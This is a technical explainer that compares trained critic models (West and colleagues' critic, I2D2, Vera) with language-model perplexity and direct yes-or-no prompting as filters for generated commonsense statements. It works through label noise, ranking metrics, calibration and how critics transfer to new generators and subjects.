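"Without interaction" means that the score is the sum of one number for the event and one for the inference. Such a score can't detect a mismatch between the two. Suppose the events are "X misses the bus" and "X catches the bus", and the inferences are "X arrives late" and "X arrives on time". Only two of the four combinations make sense. Their scores have the same total as the scores of the other two, because both totals are sums of the same four numbers. So the sensible combinations can't both score higher than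 the others.

The full critic gains 14.7 points over a random ranking, and 7.8 of these require no check of whether the halves of a triple fit together. The other 6.9 points come from the interaction between the halves. This split supports West and colleagues' conclusion that the critic catches both awkward phrasing and logical mismatches, but it doesn't mean that about half of the errors are of each kind, since AP isn't a count of errors. The event alone may also predict a mismatch. If GPT-3 tends to write bad inferences for unusual events, a critic can learn to give low scores to triples with those events without detecting what is wrong with the inference. The researchers could have separately counted the farfetched and nonsensical triples the critic removed, but they used only the combined labels.

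The critic may also be responding to surface form. As the researchers made the filter stricter, the share of triples that didn't closely resemble others in the collection rose from 68% to 80%. They suggest that GPT-3 may reuse common sentence structures when it writes inconsistent statements, and that the critic detects these structures. A critic that relies on them would work well on GPT-3's output and less well elsewhere.

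### How much noise is in the labels?

On the sample with three judges per triple, Fleiss' kappa was a moderate 40.8 out of 100, but West and colleagues also report an "accuracy agreement" of 90.5%, which sounds excellent. The formula for kappa shows how both can be true:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If judges accept 78.5% of triples, two of them agree by chance 66% of the time (0.785² + 0.215²). A kappa of 0.408 then means that two judges agree on 80% of triples. They would agree at that rate if all three judges agreed on 70% of triples and split two to one on the other 30%. The 90.5% probably measures how often a single vote matches the majority, since that would happen 90% of the time in this case.

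Each of the critic's training labels came from a single judge. Individual votes matched the three-person majority 90.5% of the time, so roughly one label in ten differs from the verdict a majority would give. The real rate is probably a bit higher, because each vote was counted in the majority it was compared with. Single judges and majorities accept about the same share of triples (79% and 78.5%), so wrong acceptances and wrong rejections must be about equally common. A majority would therefore overturn the negative labels on about 5% of all triples. Only 21% of triples have a negative label, so this is nearly a quarter of the negative labels.

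Random noise does less damage to training than this suggests. If each label flips with probability ε, a triple that deserves a positive label with probability q receives one with probability

q′ = ε + (1 − 2ε) · q

With ε = 0.1, a clearly valid triple gets a positive label 90% of the time and a clearly invalid one 10% of the time. This noise doesn't change the order of the triples, so a critic with enough data can still learn the right ranking, although its scores will be less extreme. Biases that judges share are worse, because if most judges reject true statements that they find unfamiliar, more labels of the same kind will only teach the critic to reject those statements more reliably.

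Label noise also affects the measured results, because each test triple also has only one label. A filter that kept exactly the triples a majority of judges would accept would have a measured precision of about 94%. If it ranked the triples randomly within the accepted and rejected groups, its AP would also be about 94, which is what the real critic scored. A critic that also ranked unanimous cases above contested ones could get close to 99. So it's hard to tell how much of the gap between 94 and 100 comes from the critic's mistakes. The researchers avoided most of this problem when they measured the quality of their filtered collections, because they went back to using three judges per triple.

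For I2D2, at least two of three judges chose the same answer 92.5% of the time. With four possible answers, this would happen 62.5% of the time if the judges picked at random. Bhagavatula and colleagues didn't report kappa because it can be misleading when one answer dominates. For example, two judges who each accept 95% of statements agree 90.5% of the time by chance, so actual agreement of 93% gives a kappa of only 0.26. But a low kappa is still useful in that case, because it means the judges rarely agree on which statements are invalid, and a filter has to find those statements. The I2D2 labels also don't look very skewed, since 47% of the statements were valid in the portion that Liu and colleagues later used for evaluation.

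The instructions for I2D2's judges also limit what the critic can learn. Judges were told to rely on general knowledge and choose "don't know" if they would have to look something up. One of the examples is the true statement that a flea can accelerate faster than the Space Shuttle. Over 90% of the annotators in an earlier internal survey were English speakers from the United States, and Bhagavatula and colleagues warn that their collection mostly reflects North American ideas of what is generally true. A critic trained on such labels detects departures from what the annotators consider common knowledge.

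### Vera, a critic for many subjects

The two critics described so far each learned from the output of one system. Liu and colleagues tried to build a general critic, Vera, from about 7 million statements. Hardly any were generated statements that people had judged. Most came from two knowledge bases, and the rest from 19 sets of questions and labeled statements, including the labels for the GPT-3 triples and I2D2. They turned each multiple-choice question into one statement per answer, only one of which is valid. For the knowledge bases, they made false statements by replacing the subject of a true statement with a random subject. Some of the resulting statements happen to be true, and most of the others are easy to recognize as false.

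For nine datasets, the researchers also had a small language model write 50 answers per question and added the three least probable as falsehoods, provided each had a probability below 0.15. So some of the critic's labels were based on likelihood. A rare but correct answer could be labelled false, although the researchers chose the limit after checking examples by hand.

Vera uses the encoder of T5, a Google language model, with about 5 billion parameters. A final layer turns its representation of a statement into a number z, and a sigmoid function turns z into a score s between 0 and 1. Training minimizes a sum of three losses. The first is the usual one for a yes-or-no classifier, where y is 1 for a valid statement and 0 for an invalid one:

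L_bin = −y · log s − (1 − y) · log(1 − s)

The second compares the valid statement, with output z*, to all the statements in its group:

L_mc = −log( exp(z*) / Σ exp(z) )

The third has a tenth of the weight of the others and makes the internal representations of statements with the same label more similar to one another than to those of statements with the opposite label.

The difference between the first two losses matters a great deal for a filter. Suppose the valid and invalid answers to one question get outputs of 4 and 3, and those to another question get −3 and −4. The second loss is 0.31 for both questions, because it depends only on the difference between outputs within a question, and the valid answer is ahead by 1 in both. But a filter would rank the invalid answer to the first question far above the valid answer to the second. The first loss penalizes this heavily, at 3.05 for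 each of these two statements. When Liu and colleagues trained without the first loss, performance fell substantially on true-or-false benchmarks, where each statement is judged on its own.

Training Vera first on the large, noisy knowledge-base data and then on the smaller, cleaner question data worked better than mixing the two. The constant for temperature scaling, the correction for overconfidence described earlier, was chosen to minimize the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute the ECE, statements are sorted into ten groups by score, and the gap between the mean score and the share of valid statements in each group is averaged across groups. The ECE was at most 3% on the question benchmarks but as high as 8% on statements generated by language models, so the constant evidently works less well for the statements a filter has to judge.

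### A harsh test for a filter

Liu and colleagues compared Vera with the two earlier critics on 29 benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, and counted the answer each critic scored highest as its choice. The guessing rates below follow from the number of answers per question.

| Average accuracy | 17 benchmarks in Vera's training | 5 new benchmarks, similar tasks | 7 new benchmarks, less similar tasks |
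|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 34.5% | 36.8% | 39.3% |
| Critic for GPT-3 triples | 36.6% | 38.3% | 43.4% |
| Critic for I2D2 | 55.0% | 54.8% | 67.1% |
| Vera | 85.5% | 81.7% | 83.4% |

The critic that reached an AP of 94.0 on its own triples was hardly better than guessing here. An unfamiliar subject can't be the whole explanation, because the critic got only 53% on COPA, which offers two answers per question and asks for everyday causes and effects, much like the triples. The wording of the statements and the kinds of errors probably matter as well. Vera was trained on related data, but it's also about 14 times larger than the other two, so the table doesn't show how much the broader data contributed.

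Multiple choice is a hard test for a filter because the valid statement has to score higher than every alternative. If a critic ranks a valid statement above an invalid one 90% of the time and the comparisons are independent, it picks the right answer out of four 73% of the time and out of eight only 48% of the time. The comparisons aren't independent, so the drop is usually smaller, but a decent filter can still look poor. The wrong answers are also about the same subject as the right one and are often written to be tempting, whereas many errors in generated collections are easier to spot. A critic is also at a disadvantage because it scores one answer at a time. When Liu and colleagues trained a similar model to choose among all the answers at once, it did 1.5 percentage points better than Vera.

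Multiple choice is easier than filtering in one way, though. A critic that scores every answer too high can still rank the correct one first, but if used as a filter it would let the wrong answers through.

The gap nearly disappears in tests on generated statements, which are more relevant here. On the I2D2 labels, Vera's AUROC was only 2 points higher than that of the small critic made for that task, even though Vera had also trained on I2D2 labels. On 591 statements from Rainier, a knowledge generator not used in Vera's training, Vera did about as well as the best general-purpose models with no critic training. A specialized critic can therefore be a good choice if the statements to be filtered resemble its training data.

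Vera did help as a filter for generated knowledge. Liu and colleagues had GPT-3 write background knowledge for a question-answering model, which raised the model's average accuracy from 60.5% to 67.4%. Discarding the statements that Vera scored below 0.5 raised it to 70.7%. When Rainier wrote the knowledge instead, filtering raised accuracy from 61.8% to 64.9%.

### Paraphrase and negation

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Vera isn't very robust to changes in wording such as paraphrases and negations. A small test on ChatGPT's errors fits this. They collected 27 false statements that people had reported online and wrote a corrected version of each. Vera flagged 20 of the 27 errors and, judging by the 91% precision they report, wrongly flagged about two of the corrections. In two of the nine pairs they print, Vera scored the false version higher, and both pairs depend on a single word.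 Vera gave 0.80 to the claim that it's possible to draw a diagonal in a triangle and 0.28 to the claim that it's impossible. It also gave the higher score to the claim that a lunar eclipse can follow a solar eclipse by one day. Two examples prove little, but a critic that relies on topic and phrasing would find such pairs hard, because swapping "possible" for "impossible" changes a statement's validity while barely changing its wording.

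Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Samples Constructing and Training for Commonsense Statements Estimation*, tried to fix this by training on statements with important words swapped for similar ones. They report an average accuracy of 87.5% on nine benchmarks, compared with 84.4% for Vera. But their model did worse than Vera on the two benchmarks made of closely matched true and false statements, where such training should help most. The overall gain is also uncertain because their accuracy formula scores each statement separately, so a critic that rejected everything would score 87.5% on eight-answer questions. Vera's scores on those benchmarks are for choosing the right answer.

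### New generators and new subjects

Later research suggests that critics often transfer better to new generators than to new subjects. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter critic to predict whether answers from eight language models were correct. A judge model with access to the right answers supplied the labels. On answers from Phi-3-mini, which wasn't among the eight, the critic had an AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a critic trained on Phi-3-mini's own answers. The general critic was trained on about eight times as many labeled answers, so the variety of generators may not be the only reason it did better, but the lack of Phi-3-mini answers in its training evidently did little harm.

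The results were more mixed when Xiao and colleagues trained the critic on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and applied it to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with free-form answers.

| Critic tested on TriviaQA | AUROC | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on TriviaQA | 0.895 | 84.4% | 0.023 |
| Trained on MMLU | 0.896 | 82.8% | 0.105 |
| Trained on MMLU, then recalibrated | 0.896 | 84.4% | 0.031 |

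The ranking transferred perfectly, but a given score no longer corresponded to the same chance that an answer was correct. Recalibrating on 5% of the TriviaQA data (about 700 labeled answers) fixed most of this. A critic moved to a new collection will therefore probably need some new labels, if only to set the cut-off. The ranking may transfer less well in other cases, because Xiao and colleagues also found that the critic's predictions depended substantially on how an answer was phrased, and phrasing differs between collections.

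*HalluScan* (2026) shows how badly a cut-off can fail when it is reused on a different subject. Answers to its science questions were false 93% of the time, compared with only 2.5% for its commonsense questions. Cut-offs tuned on subjects with many errors detected falsehoods with an F1 score of 0.82 to 0.85 on other such subjects, but only 0.06 on commonsense. Much of this drop comes from the low base rate of errors. If 5 of 200 answers are false, a filter that finds all 5 but also rejects 30% of the correct answers has an F1 score of only 0.15.

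Sometimes the ranking gets worse too. The detector in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026), which flags false passages within a text, had an average AUROC of 0.840 on generators seen in training and 0.808 on generators left out. Training it on one dataset and testing it on another gave 0.744 in one direction and 0.634 in the other. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) found that some classifiers that use a model's internal activations ranked answers worse than chance in a new domain.

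Some new generators are harder for a trained critic than others. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a detector trained only on mathematical answers from GPT-4o-mini also worked on answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B, but that Gemini 2.0 Flash was harder. In *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, GPT-4 was the hardest of six generators, with an AUROC of 0.781, perhaps because it made fewer and different errors. This is a concern for any critic that has to filter output from a better model than the one it was trained on.

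Some of the most encouraging results come from tests on artificial errors. *InFi-Check* (2026) reports that its fact-checker still worked when a different model inserted the errors, and *HalluPeer* (2026) found that the same change shifted the F1 score of its detector for false claims in peer reviews by only 0.01 to 0.02. But the instructions for creating the errors stayed the same, so the new errors were probably similar to the old ones. When *HalluPeer* applied a detector to 1,161 real reviews with 20 genuine errors, it found all 20 but also raised roughly 250 false alarms, a false-positive rate of 22.1%.

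*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) measured the decline in steps, using computer programs instead of statements. Its verifier rejected 91% of incorrect programs with familiar kinds of artificial errors, 84% with new kinds, and 79% when the errors came from a generator excluded from training. It rejected 74% of incorrect programs that independent systems had written while trying to solve the task. In that last test, it accepted 78% of correct programs and 26% of incorrect ones, so passing it multiplied the odds that a program was correct by 0.78/0.26 = 3. If it had rejected 91% of the incorrect programs, as it did with familiar errors, the factor would have been 8.7.

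## Which ranks generated statements better, perplexity or a critic?

Critics ranked generated statements better than perplexity did in the direct tests from 2021 to 2023. The size of their lead is much less certain, partly because the two methods may not always have ranked the same statements. The language models in these tests are also old. None is newer than GPT-4, and those used to compute perplexity date from 2019 to 2022.

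### GPT-3's likelihood on GPT-3's triples

West and colleagues used the simplest design. They ranked about 1,000 labeled triples that the critic hadn't trained on by the critic's score, by GPT-3's summed NLL and by its NLL per token. About 79% of the triples were valid. The critic had higher precision than both versions of NLL at every level of recall, and the researchers describe the NLL results as "much worse".

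Since all three scores ranked the same triples, differences in the base rate can't explain the result. At equal recall, two filters keep the same number of valid triples, so the one with higher precision must keep fewer invalid ones. Suppose 790 of 1,000 triples are valid and two filters each keep 632 of them, a recall of 80%. With hypothetical precisions of 95% and 85%, the filters would let through 33 and 112 of the 210 invalid triples, respectively. A filter with higher precision at every level of recall therefore also has a higher AUROC, and it would stay ahead at any other base rate if the kinds of errors were the same.

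The critic had one small advantage, because West and colleagues chose its training settings using the same triples. They apparently compared settings by recall at 80% precision. When 79% of the triples are valid, a filter reaches 80% precision just by ranking about a dozen invalid triples last, so this criterion can hardly have distinguished good settings from mediocre ones. They also confirmed that the critic's performance held up on a separate test set.

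A bigger concern is that the test may have understated how well likelihood can detect invalid statements. The triples cover seven relations, and the length of the inferences varies by relation. Inferences about how X feels averaged 1.8 words, while those about what could prevent the event averaged 7.5. If every word added 2 to the summed NLL, a typical feeling would have a summed NLL of 3.6 and a typical obstacle 15. A strict cut-off on summed NLL would then keep mostly feelings, whether or not they made sense.

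Averaging over tokens removes the effect of length, but feelings probably still had an advantage over obstacles. GPT-3 wrote over a million triples about feelings using only about 2,000 distinct inferences, so most of those inferences must be common words such as "lonely". For obstacles, it wrote about 874,000 distinct inferences in a similar number of triples. Ranking each relation separately would have been a fairer test of likelihood. Separate rankings are unnecessary for a critic, because it can learn from the labels that a long obstacle is as likely to be valid as a short feeling.

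West and colleagues also tested only plain NLL. They cite Feldman and colleagues as their inspiration, but that method used PMI, which corrects for word frequency. The correction might have reduced the bias toward common feelings, though it's unclear whether PMI would have performed nearly as well as the critic.

The way GPT-3 generated the triples also made the task harder for likelihood, because it had already excluded the least probable tokens. West and colleagues used nucleus sampling with a setting of 0.9, so at each step the model drew only from the smallest set of tokens that together had at least 90% of the probability. Suppose that after "X misses the bus, so X feels" a model gives "angry" 50%, "sad" 30%, "late" 15% and all other words together 5%. The first two words make up only 80%, so the set also includes "late". It excludes all other words, including "triangular", even if the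 model gave that word a 1% chance.

Nucleus sampling acts as a mild likelihood filter during generation. It removes many of the errors that NLL would catch most easily and leaves those to which the model assigned reasonably high probability. The poor result for NLL therefore shows what likelihood can add after nucleus sampling, which is less than it can do on unrestricted output. The comparison is still fair for practical purposes, since people who generate statements in bulk often truncate the probabilities in this way.

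### I2D2: 0.92 against 0.82

Bhagavatula and colleagues compared perplexity with a critic on general statements such as "birds can fly". They set aside 300 concepts with an average of about 40 prompts each, such as "A bicycle has". I2D2's generator and text-davinci-001, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, each completed every prompt ten times. They then drew 1,200 statements from each generator, four per concept, and had three people judge each statement.

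Ranking by the I2D2 critic gave an AP of 0.92, and ranking by text-davinci-001's perplexity gave 0.82. Ranking by the original GPT-2 XL's perplexity did worst. Bhagavatula and colleagues conclude that perplexity alone is not a good indicator of validity.

The ten-point difference is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't state whether the methods ranked the same statements. It refers to a single annotated test set, which suggests they did. But it also describes the precision-recall curve as showing each system's accuracy as the number of statements "it outputs" varies, which suggests that each system ranked its own statements.

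This matters because the two generators had very different base rates. In another experiment with the same test prompts, people accepted 81.9% of the statements from the instruction-tuned GPT-3. If text-davinci-001 ranked only its own statements, a random order would have given an AP of about 0.82, the same as perplexity achieved, so perplexity did no measurably better than chance. This is an inference from two separate results in the paper, but the two figures would be unlikely to match so closely otherwise.

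Perplexity could still be a weak signal of validity, because the base rate was measured on 1,200 statements and sampling error could easily put it off by two percentage points. If the true base rate was 80%, the perplexity ranking was a tenth of the way from random to perfect.

The table shows what the two scores would mean under different interpretations of the design, assuming that I2D2's statements came from its final generator, whose unfiltered output was 62% valid.

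| Statements ranked | Base rate | Perplexity (AP 0.82), progress from random to perfect | Critic (AP 0.92), progress from random to perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each system's own | 82% for GPT-3, 62% for I2D2 | 0% | 79% |
| Both systems' together | 72% | 36% | 71% |
| Only I2D2's | 62% | 53% | 79% |

The critic does well in every row, but perplexity ranges from useless to fairly good. Even the middle row may overstate how well perplexity works. Language models tend to give their own output a high probability, so text-davinci-001 may have ranked its own statements above I2D2's. Since its statements were also more often valid, this alone would raise perplexity's AP. A ranking that put all of GPT-3's statements before all of I2D2's, with each group in random order, would have an AP of 0.79. Perplexity could therefore have reached 0.82 while distinguishing valid from invalid statements only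 slightly.

GPT-2 XL's last place is hard to interpret for the same reason. People accepted only 45% of the statements in I2D2's first batch, which came from GPT-2 XL before further training. If GPT-2 XL ranked statements like these and text-davinci-001 ranked its own, GPT-2 XL would probably have the lower AP even if its perplexity separated valid from invalid statements better.

### Unequal preparation

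Even if both methods had ranked the same list in the I2D2 experiment, their preparation would have differed greatly. The critic had trained on labeled statements that the same system generated from the same kinds of prompts, so its training data shared the style and typical errors of the statements it ranked. Perplexity used no labels. The experiment therefore tests whether labeling 12,000 statements produces a better filter more than it tests whether a language model's probabilities contain information about truth.

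I2D2 had also used GPT-2 XL's likelihood twice before the test began. The researchers first used it to select prompts. They kept the least perplexing of several versions of each prompt, such as those with and without "usually" at the start, and discarded any with a perplexity above 250 per word. This filter took little compute and was useful for removing badly formed text, such as the ungrammatical prompt "Typically, a hall are planted at".

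The second use was in writing the statements. I2D2 uses beam search, which extends several partial sentences at once and keeps the most probable ones at each step (here, ten). It also penalizes breaking style rules, such as by using more than one word from a list of function words. GPT-2 XL therefore already assigned the finished statements a high probability given their prompts. Their perplexity under the same model varies less as a result, which makes it less useful for ranking them again.

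Some of GPT-3's statements show why the remaining errors are hard to detect with perplexity. Bhagavatula and colleagues print several examples, including "Board games can be attached to the wall" and "A friendship lasts about 7 years". Both are fluent, short and made of common words. If anything is wrong with them, it is that the first describes an unusual use of board games and the second gives a precise figure for something that varies widely. Neither problem necessarily makes any particular word surprising. A number, for instance, is a normal way to continue "A friendship lasts about".

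Bhagavatula and colleagues warn against reading too much into the comparison with GPT-3, because OpenAI had disclosed little about the training data of the model's different versions and newer models might do better.

### Three piles of generated statements

Liu and colleagues tested Vera and other models as filters on labeled statements from three generators. Every model ranked the same statements within each collection, which avoids the uncertainty of the I2D2 comparison.

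| Source of the statements | Statements | Valid | Base rate | Critics trained on labels from this source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 triples | 1,015 | 803 | 79% | West and colleagues' critic, Vera |
| I2D2 | 13,094 | 6,158 | 47% | I2D2's critic, Vera |
| Rainier | 591 | 424 | 72% | none |

Vera had a higher AUROC and AP than all the other models on the GPT-3 triples and the I2D2 statements, including each collection's own critic. The triples are probably the same ones that West and colleagues used to compare their critic with NLL, since the sizes of the training and evaluation portions nearly match. Vera's lead on the triples suggests that the original critic, though much better than likelihood, missed some detectable invalid triples.

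Vera's 2-point AUROC lead over the I2D2 critic on 13,094 I2D2 statements is more than sampling error, but each critic had a different advantage. Vera trained on about 26,000 labeled I2D2 statements, roughly twice as many as the I2D2 critic started with. The I2D2 critic may have been trained on some of the test statements, because the project page of Bhagavatula and colleagues lists the released labels as training data for their critics, and Liu and colleagues split these same labels into training and evaluation sets. The overlap would exist if the original split was different.

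GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5, a Google model trained to follow instructions on many tasks, were among the general-purpose models that matched Vera on Rainier's statements. Liu and colleagues asked both models whether each statement was correct. The Rainier set has only 591 statements, so if the AUROC is around 0.75, its standard error is about 2 points, and a modest difference between the models could have gone undetected.

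GPT-3.5's answer to a question also depends on token probabilities, so the filters differ in which token's probability they use. The result therefore still doesn't fit neatly with the idea that critics detect what is valid while language models reflect only what is typical.

### One model, two questions

To use GPT-3.5 as a judge, Liu and colleagues showed it a statement and asked whether it was correct according to commonsense knowledge, yes or no. They then compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word. Their score works out to:

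s = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If GPT-3.5 gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.3, the statement scores 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3) = 0.67. The remaining 0.1, which covers all other ways to begin a reply, doesn't affect the score. Statements were also scored by their perplexity under the same model, text-davinci-002. Both scores come from the same parameters, so a difference between them can't be due to one having access to more knowledge. This comparison is therefore the most informative one for explaining why likelihood falls short.

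Liu and colleagues report both scores for 16 of their multiple-choice benchmarks, six of which offer two answers per question. The averages for these six and the guessing rates in the table are calculated from the individual benchmarks' results and formats.

| Average accuracy | All 16 benchmarks | The 6 with two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.5% | 50.0% |
| Critic for GPT-3 triples | 36.0% | 52.9% |
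| Critic for I2D2 | 55.8% | 66.0% |
| GPT-3.5, perplexity | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| GPT-3.5, yes-or-no question | 76.3% | 82.4% |
| Vera | 86.6% | 90.6% |

Asking GPT-3.5 directly was 10 percentage points more accurate than using its perplexity, and did better on 14 of the 16 benchmarks. Vera, a trained critic, was another 10 points more accurate. Asking directly therefore closed about half of the gap between perplexity and Vera without any additional training. The other half can't be attributed to Vera's training labels alone, because Vera is also a different model. It is much smaller than GPT-3.5, but it had trained on questions from all 16 benchmarks.

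A plausible explanation is that the question removes some influences on likelihood that are unrelated to truth. When "Solenodons are venomous" is already in the prompt and the model only has to predict "Yes" or "No", the rarity of the word "Solenodons" no longer directly lowers the statement's score. A question also lets the model draw on text that discusses whether a claim is true. For example, people often mention the belief that bats are blind in order to correct it. Such text may raise the likelihood of the words "bats are blind", but it should also make "No" a more probable answer to the question.

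The benefit varied widely. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, accuracy rose from 45.2% with perplexity to 74.2% with the direct question. On the harder part of ARC, which contains school science exam questions, it rose from 45.2% to 68.9%. But on SciQ, perplexity did slightly better, at 86.8% compared with 86.0%. All three benchmarks cover science, so the subject alone evidently doesn't determine how well perplexity works. Perplexity may do well on SciQ because the questions are based on textbook passages, so the correct answer often completes a sentence much like one in the model's training data.

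ComVE, the benchmark most like filtering everyday statements, consists of pairs of short statements, one sensible and one contrary to common sense. Choosing the statement with the lower GPT-3.5 perplexity was correct for 85.4% of pairs. Asking GPT-3.5 directly was correct for 97.4%, which eliminated more than four fifths of the errors. Vera, which had been trained on similar pairs, scored 97.8%. At least for simple everyday statements, GPT-3.5 had most of the necessary knowledge, but its perplexity didn't fully reflect it.

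The comparison somewhat favors the direct question. Liu and colleagues tried several wordings and several OpenAI models, chose the combination that gave the best yes-or-no answers, and then computed perplexity with that model. Choosing the model that ranked statements best by perplexity might have narrowed the difference.

In another respect, multiple choice favors perplexity. The answers to one question usually produce statements with the same subject and much of the same wording, so a rare subject makes all of them less likely and doesn't affect the choice. A filter has to compare statements about different subjects. When Hu, Wilcox and colleagues tested likelihood on grammar, it did worse on a pooled list than on matched pairs. Perplexity's 75.5% on questions with two answers is therefore probably higher than its AUROC would be on a pooled list of statements.

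### A plain yes or no is not enough

The direct question lost much of its advantage when the researchers couldn't see the probabilities. OpenAI's interface for ChatGPT returned only text at the time, so Liu and colleagues counted "Yes" as 1 and "No" as 0, and added a little random noise to break ties. ChatGPT averaged 61.5% on the 16 benchmarks, less than the older GPT-3.5 averaged with perplexity. GPT-4 averaged 71.8% under the same conditions, still less than GPT-3.5 averaged on the direct question with probabilities.

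Ties explain at least part of this. If ChatGPT accepts the right answer and one wrong answer, the tie is broken by random noise, and the right answer ranks first only half the time. If the model gave probabilities instead, it might score the right answer 0.9 and the wrong one 0.6, which would rank them correctly. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may underestimate both models.

A judge that outputs only yes or no can't rank the statements within each group. If it accepts 70% of a collection, a user who wants to filter for the best 20% can't use it to choose among the accepted statements. Perplexity ranks every statement, however poorly, and so does a critic that outputs a score.

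But perplexity has no equivalent of the 0.5 mark that separates yes from no. Liu and colleagues used it only for ranking and reported no perplexity result on CommonsenseQA 2.0, a benchmark of single statements to label true or false. Asking directly didn't work very well on that benchmark. GPT-3.5 was right 60.6% of the time and Vera 68.6%, compared with 51.8% for always answering "false". So the near-perfect results on ComVE's pairs don't mean that either method can judge any everyday statement without a second one to compare it with.

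### When perplexity beats a critic

The critic that West and colleagues trained beat GPT-3's likelihood on GPT-3's triples, but it did worse than GPT-3.5's perplexity on all 16 multiple-choice benchmarks.

The I2D2 critic did worse than perplexity on 14 of the 16 datasets. On PIQA, which asks for practical ways to do things in the physical world, the critic scored 67.4% and perplexity scored 81.6%. On SciQ, the critic scored 55.1%, more than 30 points below perplexity.

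Differences between the models account for some of this reversal. GPT-3.5 is newer than the GPT-3 versions in the earlier tests and several hundred times the size of either critic. Its training text covered far more about science and everyday life than a small classifier could learn from a few thousand labels. The multiple-choice format also helps perplexity, because the wording shared within each question cancels out much of what would distort perplexity scores in a filter. The I2D2 critic and perplexity might have performed more similarly on a mixed set of statements.

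Even so, a critic's success on one collection is poor evidence that it will beat perplexity on another. The I2D2 critic beat perplexity on two benchmarks. It scored 56.5% compared with 51.2% on Social IQA, which asks about people's motives and reactions, and 88.3% compared with 85.4% on ComVE. ComVE's short statements about ordinary things are among the closest in form to those the critic was trained to judge. Vera beat perplexity on all 16 benchmarks, but it had trained on questions from every one of them.

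## How much precision is gained by keeping fewer statements?

AP and AUROC describe a whole ranking, but anyone who uses a filter has to pick one cut-off, which determines both the precision and how many statements are kept. West and colleagues tried four cut-offs on their full collection of GPT-3 triples. They measured precision on the 3,000 triples that were each rated by three judges, at least 1,000 of which remained at the strictest cut-off.

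| Triples kept | Retained share | Accepted by judges | Recall | Unaccepted triples removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5M (all) | 100% | 78.5% | 100% | 0% |
| 5.1M | 78% | 88.4% | 88% | 58% |
| 4.4M | 68% | 91.5% | 79% | 73% |
| 3.0M | 46% | 95.3% | 56% | 90% |
| 2.5M | 38% | 96.4% | 47% | 94% |

The paper gives the sizes and acceptance rates, and the last two columns follow from them. Judges would accept about 5.10 million of the 6.5 million triples (6.5 × 0.785) and 4.51 million of the 5.1 million that pass the loosest cut-off (5.1 × 0.884). Recall at that cut-off is therefore 88% (4.51/5.10). The filter removes 58% of the unaccepted triples, reducing them from 1.40 million to 0.59 million.

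The human-written collection has 0.6 million triples of the same kinds, and judges accepted 86.8% of them. The loosest cut-off gives higher precision than that, with more than eight times as many triples. The strictest leaves about 2.4 million acceptable triples, compared with about 0.5 million in the human-written collection.

Some "unaccepted" triples may be valid, because the label also covers the 2.8% of triples that at least one judge found too unfamiliar to rate. The loosest cut-off removes about 60% of the rejected triples and 40% of the unfamiliar ones. The strictest removes 94% and 89%, so it discards unfamiliar triples at almost the same rate as rejected ones.

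### The price of the last few points

The table below counts accepted triples as valid and all others as invalid. Subtracting each row from the one above it shows how much is lost at each step.

| Step | Valid triples lost | Invalid triples removed | Valid lost per invalid removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5M to 5.1M | 0.594M | 0.806M | 0.7 |
| 5.1M to 4.4M | 0.482M | 0.218M | 2.2 |
| 4.4M to 3.0M | 1.167M | 0.233M | 5.0 |
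| 3.0M to 2.5M | 0.449M | 0.051M | 8.8 |

Most of the triples discarded in the first step are invalid. The last step raises precision by 1.1 points but discards almost nine valid triples for each invalid one. Over the whole reduction from 6.5 to 2.5 million triples, an average of only 2.1 valid triples are discarded for each invalid one, which understates the loss in the last step.

About 90% of the triples discarded in the last step were valid, so they were roughly as good as the human-written collection. That figure is uncertain because only about 230 of the 3,000 rated triples fall between the two strictest cut-offs, and about 23 of those were not accepted. Given sampling error alone, the number of valid triples discarded for each invalid one could be anywhere from about 6 to 13, and the rounded collection sizes add to the uncertainty. The rise from 0.7 is still much too large to be due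 to chance.

### The best and worst possible curves

If a score had nothing to do with validity, precision would stay at the base rate, apart from chance, no matter how few statements the filter kept. A perfect score would rank every valid statement above every invalid one. With base rate b and retained share c, its precision would be:

precision = 1 if c ≤ b, and b/c if c > b

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) uses this curve as the benchmark for classifiers that can decline to answer. A perfect filter would reach 87% precision by keeping 90% of the GPT-3 triples, and 100% by keeping 78.5%.

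The loosest cut-off in the critic's table keeps almost exactly 78.5% of the triples, which is also the share that are valid, so a perfect filter keeping that many would have kept only the valid ones. The critic's precision at this cut-off is 88.4%, which is 46% of the way from random (78.5%) to perfect (100%). At the strictest cut-off it gets 83% of the way, but a perfect filter could reach 100% without discarding as many triples.

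Rabanser and Papernot prove that the gap between a real curve and the perfect one is at most the sum of five terms, which account for inherently uncertain labels, a model too weak for the task, scores in the wrong order, the small size of the test set, and a remainder for imperfect training and changes in the data. In their experiments on images, temperature scaling made scores better calibrated but hardly narrowed the gap. Averaging five separately trained networks, which changes the order of the scores, narrowed it the most. Getting more precision from the same number of kept statements therefore requires a better ranking, which rescaling the critic's scores won't provide.

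AP reduces the whole curve to one number, so two filters can have the same AP but very different precision at the number of statements a user needs. Suppose two filters rank the same ten statements, five of which are valid.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks of the valid statements | 1, 2, 6, 8, 9 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| AP | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Precision of the top 2 | 100% | 50% |
| Precision of the top 6 | 50% | 83% |

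Filter A suits someone who needs only a few very reliable statements. Filter B ranks an invalid statement among its highest, but it is much better for someone who wants to keep most of the valid ones.

### Four sources of triples

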